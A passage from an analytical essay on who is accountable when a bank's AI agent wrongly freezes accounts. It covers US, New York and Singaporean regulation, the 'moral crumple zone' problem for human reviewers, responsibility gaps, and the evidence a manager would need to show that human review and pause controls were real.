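The United States has no general equivalent of the Statement of Responsibilities. Its regulators can penalise individuals after a failure, as FinCEN did with LaFontaine at U.S. Bank, but they usually have to work out first who was in charge of what. New York comes closer to the UK's approach on transaction monitoring. Each year, the board or a senior officer of every bank it regulates must certify that the bank's monitoring meets the state's rules.

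For years, the main US guidance on checking banks' models was a 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. The agencies meant the specialists who validate a model, not staff who clear its individual outputs, but the same three qualities would make a good reviewer. The reviewer in the example may have had the competence but probably lacked the incentives and influence.

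Federal agencies revised the guidance in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI. A US bank may therefore have more detailed guidance on checking an ordinary credit-scoring model than on checking an agent that investigates customers.

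Despite the exclusion, agents are still subject to rules on credit, payments and money laundering, and a bank that wrongly freezes accounts cannot defend itself by pointing out that the guidance did not mention agents. But the bank loses a common standard to compare itself with, and its managers lose a document they could cite when asking for more reviewers.

Supervisors are still asking questions about banks' use of AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though many of these are small. In December, PYMNTS's *Banks Face a Patchwork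 of AI Rules as Washington Pushes Adoption* (2026) described a split between federal regulators, who had given banks more discretion, and states, which were adding requirements.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risks. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Firms would also need controls for human oversight, outside suppliers and monitoring after launch.

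The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and the proposal allowed firms 12 months to comply once the authority issued a final version. A bank should check the final text before relying on these terms. Separate Singaporean guidelines, in force since 2021, already call for firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Together, the proposal and these guidelines would resemble the UK's approach, but with more detail on AI and less legal force behind the personal duty.

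### The reviewer as a crumple zone

The reviewer's name is on the trader's file and the log shows that the review took 40 seconds, so a bank that wanted to discipline someone could easily choose the reviewer.

The FCA's conduct rules require almost everyone who works in a UK bank, including reviewers but not staff such as cleaners and caterers, to act with due skill, care and diligence. If the bank allowed 12 minutes for a file and the reviewer chose to spend 40 seconds, the reviewer deserves some of the blame. But if a manager assigned 500 files for a six-hour day, the reviewer had 43 seconds for each and was working at the speed the manager set.

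In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it.

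One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators took this to mean it had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. The reviewer who sees a tidy summary that omits the branch note is in a similar position.

Regulators do not always follow the tendency Elish describes. At U.S. Bank, FinCEN fined an executive, not the investigators who closed the alerts. The Senior Managers Regime also directs attention to senior staff. But public penalties are a poor guide to who is punished inside a bank, because a bank can give a reviewer a warning or a bad appraisal without a regulator hearing of it. Green's worry that a human reviewer becomes a convenient person to blame applies mainly to these internal penalties.

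A bank can reduce the problem by recording each reviewer's workload beside each decision. Anyone who later investigates a bad approval would then see that the reviewer had 500 files that day. Reviewers also need a way to refuse work they cannot check properly, and the bank should treat refusals as information about staffing, not poor performance.

### Whether anyone is really responsible

Some philosophers see a deeper problem than unfair blame, which is that there may be harms for which nobody deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its operators may be unable to control it. If people deserve blame only for what they could foresee or control, the makers and operators might not deserve any.

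Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, whose 2021 paper Mills cites, divided the problem into four gaps. The first three are that there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the person it harmed, and nobody who can account for it to the public. The fourth is that people may not know they have a duty to prevent harm, or may be unable to carry it out.

In a regulated firm, the law arguably settles in advance who answers for a mistake. If the trader's complaint succeeds, the bank owes compensation whether or not anyone foresaw the mistake. A named manager accepted responsibility for financial-crime controls before the bank introduced the agent. Nobody has to trace the error through the model to know where to send the complaint or whom the regulator should interview.

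This is a good answer on compensation and a partial one on public accountability, but it does not guarantee that an individual deserves blame. The manager's duty is to take reasonable steps, so if the manager took them and the error happened anyway, the regulator cannot punish anyone under that duty. That seems acceptable, because banks made honest mistakes before they had AI, and a customer who receives prompt compensation and a correction does not always need someone to be blamed.

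The law does less to ensure that the responsible manager can explain a decision. A manager can sign a Statement of Responsibilities and still be unable to tell the trader why the agent ignored the branch note. Signing also doesn't give the manager the information or staff needed to prevent the next mistake. Mills similarly describes accountability under an observer as clear but harder to exercise.

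An executive can fairly answer for how the bank used a bought model, even without being able to explain each of its outputs, because, unlike the reviewer, they can delay the launch, limit what the agent may do, slow it down or hire more people. There is still some merit in the criticism that the regime only shifts blame from the reviewer to the executive, since nobody at the bank can inspect the model.

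### What a manager would need to show

After a series of wrongful freezes, a regulator would probably ask the manager for evidence that the review was real. A policy that requires human approval would not be enough, since the trader's account went through such an approval.

| Evidence | What would help the manager | What would count against the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing against volume | Forecasts of the agent's output, and records of hiring or slowing the agent when it exceeded capacity | Unanswered requests for more reviewers |
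| Time per item | The full range of review times, with checks on very quick approvals | An average that nobody looked behind |
| Detection rate | Results from planted errors, measured at the normal workload | A high approval rate offered as proof of quality |
| Disagreement | Rejected recommendations, with the reasons and what the bank did about them | A rule that reviewers justify rejections but not approvals |
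| Power to stop the system | Named people who can pause the agent, and a record of drills | A pause button that only the supplier can use |

Average review time can hide rushed checks. If reviewers spend 24 minutes on half of the files and 20 seconds on the other half, they average just over 12 minutes, which is what a proper check takes at the fictional bank. A single quick approval is also weak evidence of a careless review, because some cases are easy. The manager would need to know how common quick approvals were and whether reviewers missed more planted errors in them.

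The power to stop the system matters most when something changes suddenly. Suppose all of the fictional bank's 2,000 daily items are recommendations to freeze an account, and a bad update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 10%, or 200 wrong recommendations a day. If hurried reviewers catch 30% of them, the bank wrongly freezes 140 accounts a day. A manager who can pause the agent after one day limits the harm to 140 customers. Taking five days to get the supplier's agreement would raise that number to 700.

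The records also have to date from before the failure. Minutes showing that the manager saw the detection rate falling in March and cut the agent's volume in April are strong evidence of reasonable steps. A study the bank commissions after the regulator contacts it may help it fix the process, but cannot show what the manager did at the time.

This gives managers an incentive not to measure the detection rate. A manager who measures it, finds that it is 30% and does nothing has created the best evidence against themselves, while one who never measures it can say they had no reason for concern. In a similar situation, U.S. Bank stopped its tests after they showed that it was missing suspicious activity. Unless regulators treat a failure to measure as a failure to take reasonable steps, managers who look for errors may be at greater risk than those who don't.
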